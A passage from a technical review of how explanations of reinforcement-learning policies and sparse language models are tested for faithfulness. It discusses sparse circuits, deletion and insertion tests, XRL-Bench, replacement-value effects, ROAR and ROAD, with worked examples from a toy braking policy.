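Some of the paper's other evidence is less circular. Wang and colleagues removed neurons one at a time from a driving policy. Removing either of the two neurons whose trees depended mostly on vehicle speed, or the one for which the fitting found no useful split, had almost no effect on staying on the road. Removing any of the other five cut performance from 1.00 to 0.29 or less. The trees did worse when used in reverse, to infer the situation from a neuron's activity. In the pendulum task, only 24% to 47% of the inferred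 conditions were true of the actual state.

Ten people tried to predict which of two steering angles the car would choose. They were right 65% of the time for neural circuit policies and 60% for the other designs, where guessing would give 50%. But they saw the camera image along with the extracted rules, and no comparison group saw the image alone, so they may have predicted the angle from the road rather than the rules.

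### Sparse weights and separate modules

Neural circuit policies have few connections and did well on most of these scores, which raises the question of whether removing connections is enough to make a network understandable.

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a policy for a 4 × 4 grid, where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding three moving balls. The eight inputs are the horizontal and vertical positions of the goal and the balls relative to the agent, and the four actions are steps left, right, up and down. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units each, for a total of 4,864 weights.

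They gave each neuron a position on a plane and added a penalty to the training loss:

λ · Σ (distance between the two neurons) · |weight|

The penalty is larger for longer connections. During training, an algorithm also swapped neurons within a layer whenever that lowered the total penalty. As λ increased, the network split into two modules, one for horizontal movement and one for vertical movement, though the first layer of weights still mixed the two.

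Soligo and colleagues measured the split with a score from network science that compares the total weight of connections inside modules with the amount expected if connections were random. This score is called modularity, but it differs from the modularity score used by Wang and colleagues. The average rose from 0.12 without the penalty to about 0.53 at the penalty level where two modules appeared in every training run. However, a standard algorithm for finding modules divided the network too finely, and the method that matched the visible split had to be set to find two modules.

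Soligo and colleagues then set all the weights and biases in one module to −5. Disabling the horizontal module eliminated left and right moves, and disabling the vertical module eliminated up and down moves. This is weak evidence about what the modules compute, because each module includes its own action outputs, and large negative values there would suppress those actions anyway. The remaining module still worked, which is stronger evidence. Its moves ended in failure 8% of the time, compared with 9% to 11% in the intact network. Soligo and colleagues did not report how often an agent moving at random along one axis would fail.

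Average return fell by 13.7% when the modules first appeared and by 20.6% when they appeared consistently. The experimenters could delete 85% of the sparse networks' parameters without further loss, compared with 10% for ordinary networks. About 700 weights still remained, far more than anyone can keep in mind. The modules show which part of the network handles which axis, but not how it chooses between left and right.

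The most detailed work on sparse weights uses language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they searched for the smallest part of the network that still does the task well, called a *circuit*. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

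Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", so they also spent about a day studying each of three circuits by hand. One circuit measured how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did, even in the full model. A successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so the approach is impractical for the largest systems.

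A small circuit can also misrepresent the model it came from. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then applied the same search to a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

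In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many circuits did this and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training, and warns against treating small size and good task performance as the only goals.

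Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined one weight at a time without choosing tasks in advance. They set each weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back. They then restored it only where the rule did not apply, which should bring back very little if the rule is correct. A rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and to keep working on new text.

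By this standard, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights were interpretable in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Sparse training helps, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable description. Some of them may follow patterns that such short rules can't express. The percentages also depend on the language model that writes the rules. Changing that model moved the results by up to about 30 percentage points in a less strict version of the test. A successful rule describes only when a weight matters and, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out, not what the weight computes.

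## Faithfulness tests that remove inputs

A short explanation can misdescribe the policy, so a test of faithfulness has to involve the policy itself. The usual test is to change the features an explanation marks as important and record how the policy responds. Cheng and colleagues describe two forms of this test in reinforcement learning. Researchers either remove the critical features and expect the agent to do much worse, or remove the other features and expect little difference. The two forms can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

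### Removing a set of features or keeping only that set

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for language models that highlight the words behind an answer, gives formulas for the two forms. Let s(x) be the model's score for its original decision on input x, and let R be the set of features that the explanation selects.

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

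Comprehensiveness should be high, because the score should fall when the important features are removed. Sufficiency is the drop in score when only the important features are kept. It should be low, because those features alone should nearly preserve the score.

DeYoung and colleagues simply delete words from a text. Most policy networks need a fixed number of inputs, so a tester has to put some replacement value in the place of each removed feature. For the braking policy, let that value be 0. In state (1, 1, 1) the score is 0.5, and two explanations with two features each give these results:

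| Explanation | Score without these features | Comprehensiveness | Score with only these features | Sufficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors {x1, x2} | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sensor 1 and high speed {x1, x3} | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The sensor pair is better on comprehensiveness and the pair with speed is better on sufficiency, because the sensors duplicate each other. Either sensor keeps the obstacle signal at 1, so removing the selected features causes the largest drop only if they include both sensors. When the test keeps only the selected features, a second sensor adds nothing and takes a place that speed could have had. An explanation with all three features would get the best value on both measures (1.5 and 0), but it would only list the whole input.

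Each pair correctly answers a different question. Sensor 1 and speed were enough to make the car brake, while the two sensors are the pair of readings the score depended on most. Shanklin and colleagues construct a similar conflict with four features. Restoring a feature never lowers the score in their example or in the braking policy, so the conflict can arise without any strange behaviour from the model.

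A high comprehensiveness score means only that the policy's score for this action falls when these features are set to this replacement value. It does not show how the policy combines the features. For example, the sensor pair scores 1.0 whether the policy takes the maximum of the two sensors or their average.

The scores also need a baseline, since removing almost anything may disturb a network. DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by importance, averaged each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and did the same for random rankings. On film reviews, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's probability for its original answer by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.058 for random words. On a task about pairs of short sentences, the words with the highest attention weights (the weights a network uses to combine information from different words) had a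 sufficiency loss of 0.583, which was worse than the 0.487 for random words.

The film reviews also show that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. Attention weights matched the words that people had marked better than LIME did (agreement scores of 0.417 and 0.280), but removing LIME's words affected the model more than removing the words attention ranked highest (0.187 against 0.129).

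### Removing features in order of importance

An attribution ranks the features without saying where the important ones end. The common procedure therefore goes through the whole ranking:

1. Rank the features from most to least important according to the explanation.
2. Put the replacement value in the place of the top feature or, in an image, the top group of pixels.
3. Run the policy on the altered input and record its score for the original action.
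4. Repeat with the next feature until none is left.
5. Plot the score against the share of features removed and compute the area under the curve.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, named this test *deletion*. A small area is good, because removing the most important pixels should make the score collapse early. Their *insertion* test starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant colour. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, the choice of replacement changed which of the two best explainers did better on deletion.

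With policies, testers also have to choose which output to record. If blacking out part of a game frame lowered the Q-value of every action by the same amount, a curve of Q-values would drop even though the agent would still make the same move. Zuo and colleagues record the probability of the chosen action, which depends on how that action compares with the alternatives.

For the braking policy, three rankings give the following curves, again with 0 as the replacement value. The areas can be negative because the braking score is not a probability.

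| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, sensor 1, sensor 2 | 0.5, 0, 0, −1 | −0.08 | −1, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.08 |
| Sensor 1, speed, sensor 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, −1 | 0.08 | −1, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Sensor 1, sensor 2, speed | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1 | −0.08 | −1, 0, 0, 0.5 | −0.08 |

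The sequential attribution (1, 0, 0.5) from the discussion of sparsity ranks sensor 1 first and speed second. Of the three rankings, this one does best on insertion and worst on deletion. The Shapley values (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) are all equal, so their result depends entirely on how the test breaks ties.

The other two rankings tie on deletion because each selects the best set at a different size. The best single feature to remove is speed, but the best pair is the two sensors, so no ranking can select the best set at both sizes. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) prove in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that the ranking with the best area also selects the best set at every size, provided that each best set contains the next smaller one, which may not hold when inputs are duplicated.

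Møller and colleagues also prove that insertion and deletion are equivalent when both use the same replacement. This is consistent with the table because their deletion formula removes the *least* important features first, which is the same as reading the insertion curve backwards. Petsiuk and colleagues remove the most important features first, and in that order the two tests can disagree even with identical replacements.

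Removing the pixels of an 84 × 84 frame one at a time takes 7,056 queries to the policy for each explanation. Møller and colleagues use fewer queries by measuring the curve only at randomly chosen sizes. If scores lie between 0 and 1, their error bound implies that about 180 sizes are enough to estimate the area under the curve to within 0.1 with 95% probability.

Møller and colleagues use this shortcut to train an explainer directly on the area under the curve. They argue that anyone who accepts the area as a measure of faithfulness should optimise it. That is consistent, but a high score then mostly confirms that the training worked, as with explainers trained to be sparse. They therefore also report measures they did not train for, such as how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

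VisionMask, the explainer by Zuo and colleagues, has a similar advantage. It is trained so that the policy tends towards its original action when only the highlighted pixels remain, and towards indifference between actions when only the others remain. VisionMask had the best insertion score in all six environments tested and the best deletion score in five. The exception was Super Mario Bros, where RISE had a better deletion score (18.9% against 20.4%, lower being better) but a much worse insertion score (38.0% against 67.6%, higher being better).

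The shape of the maps does not explain this result. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that, for image classifiers, sharp maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. RISE's maps for Super Mario Bros were almost evenly spread, yet they scored best on deletion and poorly on insertion. In a driving simulation, Zuo and colleagues found deletion areas between 19.8 and 20.9 for all six explainers. They did not include a random ranking, so even the best explainer may be no better than chance.

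### Predicting how far the score will fall

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the attributions. A test by Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also uses their sizes. It treats the attribution as a prediction of how much the score will change, and averages the squared error:

infidelity = average over I of ( Σ I_i·φ_i − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )²

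Here φ_i is the attribution of feature i, and I_i is the amount the tester subtracts from it. A lower score is better. In state (1, 1, 1), setting a feature to 0 means subtracting 1, so the predicted drop is the sum of the attributions of the removed features. The actual drop is 0 for either sensor alone, 0.5 for speed alone or with one sensor, 1.0 for the two sensors together, and 1.5 for all three features.

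| Attribution (x1, x2, x3) | Infidelity, one feature removed | Infidelity, two removed | Infidelity, all removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time (0, 0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| In sequence (1, 0, 0.5) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Shapley values (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Sensors only (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Which attribution gets a perfect infidelity of 0 depends on how many features the tester removes at a time. For the same decision by the same policy, a perfect attribution gives all the weight to speed if the tester removes single features, but no weight to speed if the tester removes pairs.

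Yeh and colleagues prove that, in general, the best explanation depends on which changes the tester makes. Attributions computed by removing single features score best when the test also removes single features. The gradient (the slope of the output with respect to each input) scores best when the changes are vanishingly small, and Shapley values score best when the test removes one particular mix of feature sets. An explainer can therefore score best because its method resembles the test. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing whole squares, since removing scattered pixels takes away little information when their neighbours remain.

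### XRL-Bench

By 2024 there were many ways to explain a policy's actions but no shared set of policies on which to compare them. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, provided one. They trained agents in six games and stored the states and actions. Four of the games describe the state as a list of numbers, from 4 in Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) to 520 in a commercial basketball game. The other two, Breakout and Pong, use images. Four scores measure what Xiong and colleagues call *fidelity*:

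| Score | Change to the input | What it measures | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Set the K most important features to 0 | Share of states with the same action as before | Lower |
| AUM | Set the K least important features to 0 | Share of states with the same action as before | Higher |
| PGI | Add a little random noise to the K most important features | Average size of the change in the output | Higher |
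| PGU | Add a little random noise to the K least important features | Average size of the change in the output | Lower |

Each reported number is an area over all values of K, or over every tenth value for images. Xiong and colleagues describe AUM as a measure of disparity, but they treat higher values as better, which only makes sense if it measures agreement.

AIM and AUM are similar to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but they lose information because they count actions instead of measuring scores. In state (1, 1, 1), removing either of the two pairs of features stops the car from braking, so AIM would be the same for both, although removing one pair lowers the score twice as much as removing the other. PGI and PGU keep the size of the change but ignore its direction, so a feature that lowered the action's score counts as much as one that raised it.

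Xiong and colleagues compared seven explainers on the games with numerical states. One was their own TabularSHAP, which trains an ensemble of decision trees to imitate the policy's actions and then computes Shapley values for the trees. The table shows results for four of the seven on Cart Pole and on Lunar Lander, the spacecraft-landing task.

| Game and score | TabularSHAP | DeepSHAP | SARFA | TabularLIME |
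|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, AIM (lower is better) | 0.116 | 0.188 | 0.388 | 0.323 |
| Lunar Lander, AUM (higher is better) | 0.693 | 0.663 | 0.363 | 0.472 |
| Lunar Lander, PGI (higher is better) | 5.258 | 5.988 | 4.953 | 6.179 |
| Lunar Lander, PGU (lower is better) | 4.895 | 4.321 | 5.169 | 3.755 |
| Cart Pole, AIM (lower is better) | 0.134 | 0.377 | 0.602 | 0.613 |
| Cart Pole, AUM (higher is better) | 0.960 | 0.740 | 0.558 | 0.564 |
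| Cart Pole, PGI (higher is better) | 0.452 | 0.651 | 0.503 | 0.646 |
| Cart Pole, PGU (lower is better) | 0.522 | 0.324 | 0.569 | 0.329 |

On Lunar Lander, TabularSHAP had the best AIM and AUM of the seven explainers, and TabularLIME had the best PGI and PGU. The two pairs of scores disagreed more sharply on Cart Pole. TabularSHAP had the features in the right order when they were set to 0, but adding noise to the features it ranked as unimportant moved the output more than adding noise to the important ones (0.522 against 0.452). TabularLIME had the right order under noise, but the policy kept its action more often when the features TabularLIME ranked as important were set to 0 than when the unimportant ones were (0.613 against 0.564).

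Xiong and colleagues blame the noise tests, whose effects they consider unpredictable in complex models. Another possible cause is the tree ensemble, which learns which action the policy takes but not the values behind the choice. Its Shapley values could therefore identify the features that decide the action and still miss those that change the output. The experiment does not separate the two causes. In either case, TabularSHAP explains the tree ensemble, so it can be faithful to the policy only as far as the ensemble uses the same features.

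The way the scores were selected also favours some explainers. Because it isn't obvious whether a large negative attribution makes a feature important, Xiong and colleagues ranked the features by both raw value and absolute value, and kept the better result for each score. An explainer's AIM and PGI may therefore come from different rankings, so its four scores on a game may not describe any single explanation. SARFA can't benefit from this selection because it produces only positive values, for which the two rankings are identical. TabularSHAP still fails on Cart Pole, where even its best PGI is below its best PGU, so the two scores are in the wrong order under both rankings.

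On images, the results depended on the game. In Breakout, setting the unimportant pixels to 0 left the action unchanged in 63% to 66% of cases for the three explainers that use the network's gradients. In Pong, the action stayed the same in only 15% to 17% of cases for all five explainers tested, which is about what picking one of Pong's six actions at random would give (17%). Either none of the explainers found the pixels that the Pong policy needs, or blanking out pixels disrupts that policy whichever ones are removed. XRL-Bench doesn't include a random ranking of pixels that would help to decide between these explanations.

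The same paper also gives evidence from a case study. Computer-controlled fighters in a commercial game made a basic attack twice before a special move, where expert players make it once. TabularSHAP indicated that the main reason was an input that marked the special move as unavailable. Engineers traced this to a programming error that kept the game from registering, after an attack, that the fighter was still on the ground. After they fixed it, the fighters learned the expert sequence.

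### Benchmarks since XRL-Bench

XRL-Bench did not become a common standard. A year later, *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still listed the lack of standardised benchmarks as an obstacle to comparing results. Two more recent proposals use other tests instead of ranking features.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, check whether an explanation predicts what the policy will do in a changed state. They trained three policies in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and makes tools. One policy seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters, so general knowledge of the game is not enough to predict their actions. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a state and a question. A language model derives five predictions from the explanation, each of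 the form "after this edit to the state, the policy will take this action". The researchers then make the edits, run the policy and score the explanation by the share of correct predictions.

Because the edits can set a feature to any valid value, this test does not depend on one replacement such as 0. It also works for written explanations, which have no ranking of features to delete. The best existing approach scored 0.20. A new method by Kim and colleagues, which tests the claims in a draft explanation on the policy and removes those that fail, scored 0.46. When the language model reflected on its draft without testing it, the score was 0.18. The new method checks its claims with the same kind of edits that the benchmark uses, which may explain some of its lead. The test questions also depend on the explanation, and Kim and colleagues warn that an explanation with only a few simple claims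 may get easier questions.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a benchmark to measure the kind of benefit the fighting-game engineers got from their explanation. They would break an agent on purpose, for example by training it with a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99 or by making a temperature sensor read 5 °C too high. A language model that writes code would then use an explanation method to find and repair the fault, and the repaired agent's performance would be the score. Runs without an explanation method would provide a lower reference point, and runs with a plain description of the fault would provide an upper one. The benchmark is still a design without results. It would measure usefulness, which can differ from faithfulness, but a method that beat the runs without explanations would at least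 have given the language model information that was not obvious from the code and the agent's behaviour.

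## Why removal tests give conflicting verdicts

On Lunar Lander, one explainer in XRL-Bench ranked first when the testers set features to 0, and another ranked first when they added noise. Such conflicts arise partly because the result of a removal test depends on the value that replaces a feature, the output the tester records, and how the policy reacts to inputs it wasn't trained on. Two tests can also conflict because they check different claims about the policy, and better measurement can't resolve that kind of conflict.

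### The replacement value

Any value that replaces a feature also carries information. In the braking policy, a sensor reading of 0 means that no obstacle is near. In state (0, 0, 0), the car doesn't brake because the road is clear and the speed is low. Setting features to 0 changes nothing in this state, so by this test no input matters. Setting them to 1, one at a time, raises the score by 1, 1 and 0.5, so by this test all three inputs matter.

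Most Atari games have dark backgrounds, so black often means "nothing here" in the same way. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, measured how much the replacement matters. They trained agents to play Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, then compared five methods of making saliency maps. All five alter parts of the frame and record how the agent's Q-values change:

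- Occlusion Sensitivity slides a small black square over the frame and records the Q-value of the chosen action.
- Noise Sensitivity, the method of Greydanus and colleagues, blurs small circles and adds up the changes for all actions.
- SARFA covers small circles with black and looks for changes specific to the chosen action.
- RISE uses random masks.
- LIME uses patches of similar pixels, and Huber and colleagues tried three ways of dividing the frame into them.

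They scored the maps with an insertion test on 1,000 states per game. The test restored 84 pixels at a time (1.2% of the frame) to a frame of replacement values, and a higher score is better. The replacement was either black or random pixel values. The recorded output was either the advantage of the original action or its Q-value, divided by the Q-value for the intact frame. Random maps served as a baseline. These are the results for Pac-Man:

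| Method | Q-value, black | Q-value, random | Advantage, black | Advantage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| LIME (best of three versions) | 2.83 | 0.67 | 0.94 | −0.36 |
| Random maps | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

When removed pixels were replaced with black, Occlusion Sensitivity scored almost six times as high as random saliency maps on the Q-value, but when they were replaced with random values, it scored lower than random maps. The same change moved SARFA from the best score to the worst on the advantage.

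The verdicts conflict because of the colour that the explainers themselves use. When Huber and colleagues gave Occlusion Sensitivity a grey square instead of a black one, its Q-value score with random replacement rose to 2.98, and its score with black fell to 0.32. SARFA's scores changed in the same way when it blurred the circles instead of blacking them out. Some methods use blurring to avoid depending on a colour, but here it had much the same effect as grey.

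Covering part of a dark background with a black square barely changes the image, so maps made with black squares probably rank the background last. This ranking does no harm when the test restores pixels onto a black frame, because the frame already matches the background closely. But when the test starts from a frame of random values, the background remains noise until late in the test.

The scores vary widely between states. Occlusion Sensitivity's score of 3.08 has a standard deviation of 3.2, so an average over 1,000 independent states would have a standard error of about 0.1. The real uncertainty is larger because states from the same stretch of play resemble each other, but a drop from 3.08 to 0.54 is still unlikely to be due to chance. Other differences are too small to interpret. In Space Invaders with random replacement, the five methods had advantage scores of 0.66 to 0.87 and random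 maps scored 0.89, with standard deviations of about 3 to 4, so this version of the test can't distinguish any of the methods from random maps.

Huber and colleagues tried to find settings that work with both replacements. They tested 4,918 combinations and chose the ones with the best combined results among those that took at most about three seconds per map. The settings chosen for Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA still used black, because a very high score with one replacement can make up for a poor score with the other.

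Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that the best attribution depends on what replaces a removed feature, even for a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b. Setting feature i to 0 lowers the output by w_i·x_i, while adding a random number between 0 and 1 changes it by w_i/2 on average, whatever the value of x_i. With weights (2, 1) and inputs (1, 3), zeroing the features lowers the output by 2 and 3, so the second feature matters more. Adding noise changes the output by 1 and 0.5 on average, so the first matters more. They also compared over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 photographs and found that the ranking by deletion score changed considerably with the replacement. Møller and colleagues use two replacements in their evaluation because of this sensitivity.

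### The output that the test records

A Q-value can fall just because the whole situation looks worse, while the advantage reflects only the choice of action. The best-scoring method often depended on which of the two was measured. With black replacement, SARFA had the best advantage scores in Pac-Man, Frostbite and Space Invaders, but Occlusion Sensitivity had the best Q-value scores in the first two games and a version of LIME had the best in the third. That version of LIME also scored best on both measures in Breakout.

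The score display at the edge of the screen helps explain the difference. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined marked it as relevant, while the other methods' maps regularly did. The display shows how well the game is going, but not which way Pac-Man should turn. A map that marks it may therefore be faithful to the agent's estimate of the state's value, while a map that omits it may be faithful to the agent's choice of action. The advantage is the appropriate quantity to measure when explaining why the agent chose a particular action.

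Testers of language models also have to choose what to measure. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) counts how often removing words flips the model's prediction, instead of measuring the change in probability. One of its explainers scores each feature by zeroing it and measuring the effect, which should in theory give the best result on changes in probability. It may not do best when the test counts flips, because a large change in probability doesn't always flip the prediction.

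Using an explainer also means choosing an output to explain, and Huber and colleagues found a fault in one such choice by running a *parameter-randomisation check*. The check replaces the weights of the agent's output layer with random numbers, makes a new map for the same frame and compares it with the original. It then randomises the next layer down, and so on. If a map depends on what the agent learned, it should change a lot.

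The Noise Sensitivity maps changed little when the output layer became random, although that layer has the greatest influence on the decision. Blacking out the circles instead of blurring them made almost no difference. The cause was the formula for importance:

importance = ½ Σ_a [ output_a(original frame) − output_a(blurred frame) ]²

The sum includes all actions a, so it picks up almost any disturbance in the layer below, regardless of how the output layer uses it. When Huber and colleagues counted only the change for the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the learned weights. LIME's maps also stayed similar on one of the three similarity measures, but probably for a harmless reason. LIME divides a given frame into the same patches each time, and that measure responds to the edges between patches.

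Failing the check is good evidence against a method, but passing it proves little, because a generator that drew a new random map for every set of weights would pass easily. Huber and colleagues therefore used the check only to find methods that don't work at all.

### Inputs that the policy never meets

In state (1, 1, 1), setting sensor 1 to 0 produces (0, 1, 1), a conflict between the sensors that never occurs in normal driving. Of the seven ways to remove one or more features from this state, four produce such a conflict. Training on normal driving gives the network no reason to handle these conflicts in any particular way. Three networks that behave identically in normal driving can therefore give different results when a tester removes one feature at a time:

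| How the network combines the sensors | Drop without sensor 1 | Drop without sensor 2 | Drop without high speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(x1, x2): either sensor is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x1: only sensor 1 counts | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| min(x1, x2): both must agree | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Each row correctly describes how that network responds to a conflict, which is what an engineer studying sensor failures needs to know. But if someone asks why the car brakes in ordinary traffic, the answer they get is based on states that never occur there.

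Large networks can break down on abnormal inputs. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs, and a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on such damaged photographs reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for classification, which the first network had failed to use. Huber and colleagues noticed that their game agents sometimes gave a higher value to a frame made up entirely of replacement pixels than to the real frame.

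Picard and colleagues measured how abnormal an image is by comparing the network's internal activity with its activity on normal images. The insertion test starts from a frame with no real content, so 80% of its score came from highly abnormal images, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. They found that insertion gave more stable rankings than deletion, but they attribute this to insertion giving the highest scores to maps that bring the image back to normal fastest. For the Atari agents, even insertion rankings depended heavily on what replaced the removed pixels.

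Picard and colleagues tested constant values, noise, local averages and several other replacements, and none removed information well while keeping the images normal. The braking policy shows why this is difficult. If sensor 2 reads 1, the only normal reading for sensor 1 is also 1, so a realistic replacement leaves the input unchanged. The tester can remove the obstacle from the input only by changing both readings, but then can't measure the effect of sensor 1 alone.

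Picard and colleagues generate a replacement image for each network that leaves its last hidden layer inactive. This better balances removing information with keeping images normal. But because the replacement depends on the network, the test would differ between policies.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called *RemOve And Retrain* (ROAR) to separate the loss of information from the shock of an abnormal input:

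1. Use an explainer to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top pixels, such as 10% or 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall means a better explainer.

The method's first test used artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 were informative, and removed the uninformative features first. This is the worst possible ranking, but without retraining, accuracy fell as quickly as it would under a good one. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to disappear. On photographs, three common explainers did no better than random rankings. Only two methods clearly did better. One averages the squares of many noisy maps, and the other takes their variance.

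Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the one the explainer was applied to. They argue that when accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. When accuracy doesn't fall, the removed pixels may have been unimportant, or the remaining pixels may carry the same information. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR is more informative about an explainer's ability to find a dataset's key features than about a particular model.

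Suppose the braking policy uses only sensor 1, and an explainer correctly ranks that sensor first. ROAR removes sensor 1 and retrains the network, which can then use sensor 2 to brake correctly in every normal state. ROAR would record no drop in performance and give the correct explanation a bad score.

Retraining can also change which states a policy visits, because a policy's actions determine its later states. Suppose an engineer hides the speed reading and retrains the car by reinforcement learning. The new policy might brake for every obstacle, or drive slowly everywhere so that it never needs the speed reading. Its return would measure how well a car can drive without that reading, but the engineer wanted to know how the original policy used it.

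The engineer could keep the states fixed by training the new network to copy the original network's actions from a record of normal driving. But this would measure only how well the remaining inputs predict those actions. Sensor 2 and the speed predict them perfectly, even if the original network doesn't use sensor 2.

### Alternatives to retraining

The shape of the removed region can also reveal the correct output. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network to classify small photographs from the masks alone, without any pixel values. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for full images. A retrained game policy could also learn from the masks. If an explainer marks the left side of the frame whenever the agent moves left, the new policy can infer the move from the position of the removed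 region. Performance would then hardly fall, and a good explainer would get a poor score.

Rong and colleagues' test, *Remove and Debias* (ROAD), hides the mask by replacing each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The four direct neighbours count for 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones for 1/12 each, with a little noise added to make the pattern harder to detect. With a fixed replacement value, the rankings from removing the most important pixels first and the least important first were almost uncorrelated (0.01). With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.58. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar (correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal), so ROAD skips the retraining. Evaluating one explainer took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

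ROAD tests the original network without retraining it, which is a major advantage for policies. But it relies on neighbouring pixels being similar. A robot's list of joint positions and speeds has no such neighbours, so the tester would have to estimate a missing value from other inputs, and a good estimate restores the information the test was meant to remove. Rong and colleagues also found that removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first still gave somewhat conflicting results. They suggest that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because an explainer may be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

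Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found another weakness in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Blurring a finished attribution map can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD result in 78 of 81. This is probably because the test then removes connected regions instead of scattered pixels, and neighbouring pixels can't make up for a missing region. On photographs of birds, a retrained network had 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry the maps are along with the scores.

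Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the network on inputs with randomly hidden parts, so that it gets used to missing inputs without an explainer choosing them. When they test an explainer, they remove only a random portion of the features it marked, and never more than they hid during fine-tuning. Because the fine-tuning masks are random, they can't reveal an input's class, and one copy works for all explainers.

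To check their method, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to an explainer's maps, so they knew the correct order of the maps in advance. The table gives the rank correlation with this order for two explainers on small photographs in 100 classes, when the test removes important features. Signs are set so that 1 is a perfect result.

| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|
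| Removal without retraining | 0.68 | −0.81 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 |

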